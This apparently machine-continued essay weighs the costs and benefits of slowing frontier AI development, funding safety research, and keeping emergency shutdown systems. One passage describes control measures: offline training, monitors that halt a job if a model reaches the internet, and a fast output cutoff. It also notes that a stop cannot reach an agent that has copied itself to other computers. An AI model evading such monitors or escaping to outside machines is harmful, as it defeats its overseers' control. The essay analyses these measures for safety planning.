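Suppose customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and the company uses the freed computing power for safety research, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if it starts at 25%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. So at that level of lost service, almost all the benefit comes from doing more safety research rather than from slowing capability research.

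This result counts against a pause, but it depends on how the company divides its computers. In Gan's model, once capability research takes more than about 64% of them, slowing that research becomes the cheaper way to fund extra safety work, even if customers could use every computer the slowdown eventually frees. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures some slowing makes sense.

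The model gives a sceptic no evidence that the danger is real, but it shows how much the case for a delay depends on the size of the loss. In both versions, the extra safety research removes nearly half of the danger. The same proportional reduction would lower a 1% chance of catastrophe by about half a percentage point. Giving up two months of services would then be worthwhile if a catastrophe meant losing more than about 35 years of those services. Someone who expects a catastrophe to be permanent could accept that trade even at a 1% chance, if they also believe safety research works as well as Gan assumes.

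### Which beliefs would justify a slowdown?

Slowing the whole frontier would cost far more than the $1 billion pause in the worked example. The delay estimate is based on nearly five releases a year, so during a one-year slowdown a developer would be missing one new model at the start and five by the end, or three on average. At $16 million a day for each missing model, the slowdown would cost that developer $17.5 billion. The cost for five such developers would be about $88 billion, rounded up to $100 billion in the following comparison.

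Suppose the slowdown would prevent one catastrophe in five. The choice then depends on how bad a catastrophe would be:

| Loss in a catastrophe | Expected value favours slowing if the chance is above | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Never | Continue | Continue |
| $800 billion | 63% | Slow down | Continue |
| $10 trillion | 5% | Slow down | Slow down |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.05% | Slow down | Slow down |

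Maximin favours slowing once the loss exceeds $500 billion, because the average harm prevented is then greater than the cost. Minimax regret favours it only once the loss exceeds $1 trillion. Expected value also depends on the probability of the loss. If human extinction counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion or more, slowing is worthwhile when the chance of extinction is above 0.05%, and even quite a sceptical reader might put it higher than that.

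As in the worked example, both rules switch to continuing if the scenarios include one in which a slowdown lets a careless rival cause an equally large catastrophe. Under expected value, slowing down is better only if a catastrophe at full speed is more than five times as likely as one caused by the slowdown, because slowing down prevents only one in five of the catastrophes that would happen at full speed. If it prevented half, the ratio would drop to two to one. The two sides disagree mainly about these probabilities, and the size of the catastrophe does not help to settle the disagreement.

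### Preparing to stop

A developer that never plans to pause may still need to stop a run quickly, as OpenAI did in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes OpenAI's current safeguards. Models train without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

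Suppose six engineers maintain such a system and the company rehearses a shutdown four times a year, idling a thousand researchers for an hour each time. This costs $8 million a year, the same as delaying a new model by half a day. If the system prevented one in twenty of the $6 billion catastrophes in the worked example, it would break even at about a 3% chance of catastrophe. The system is low-regret for a developer that already monitors its models well.

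Monitoring is the expensive part. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. A developer that spent $1 billion a year running those models would pay another $200 million a year for monitoring. If monitoring and a working stop together prevented half of the $6 billion catastrophes, they would break even if the annual chance of one were about 7%. Monitoring also catches ordinary faults and intruders, so the break-even chance is probably lower.

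A fast stop cannot recover stolen data or shut down an agent that has moved to somebody else's computers. Managers may also approve riskier runs because they trust the switch, which is one reason to rehearse it and record how often it fails. A company should decide beforehand what would allow it to restart, or a halt meant to last days could easily last weeks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases like those in aviation.

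Governments can also prepare for a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could order one today with little setup, but that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Officials would need auditors who can check how companies use their computers, and reliable measures of what models can do. Suppose this preparation costs $50 million a year and would reduce the cost of a $100 billion slowdown by 1%, or $1 billion. The preparation breaks even if the chance of needing a slowdown in any given year is 5%.

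A government with an easy way to pause AI may use it too readily. If being prepared added a one in 2,000 chance each year of an unnecessary $100 billion slowdown, the expected cost would rise by $50 million a year, and the break-even chance would double to 10%. Government preparation is therefore low-regret only if the law restricts when officials can order a slowdown. The law should at least require them to publish their reasons and set an end date. Anthropic's customers had neither published reasons nor an end date in June.
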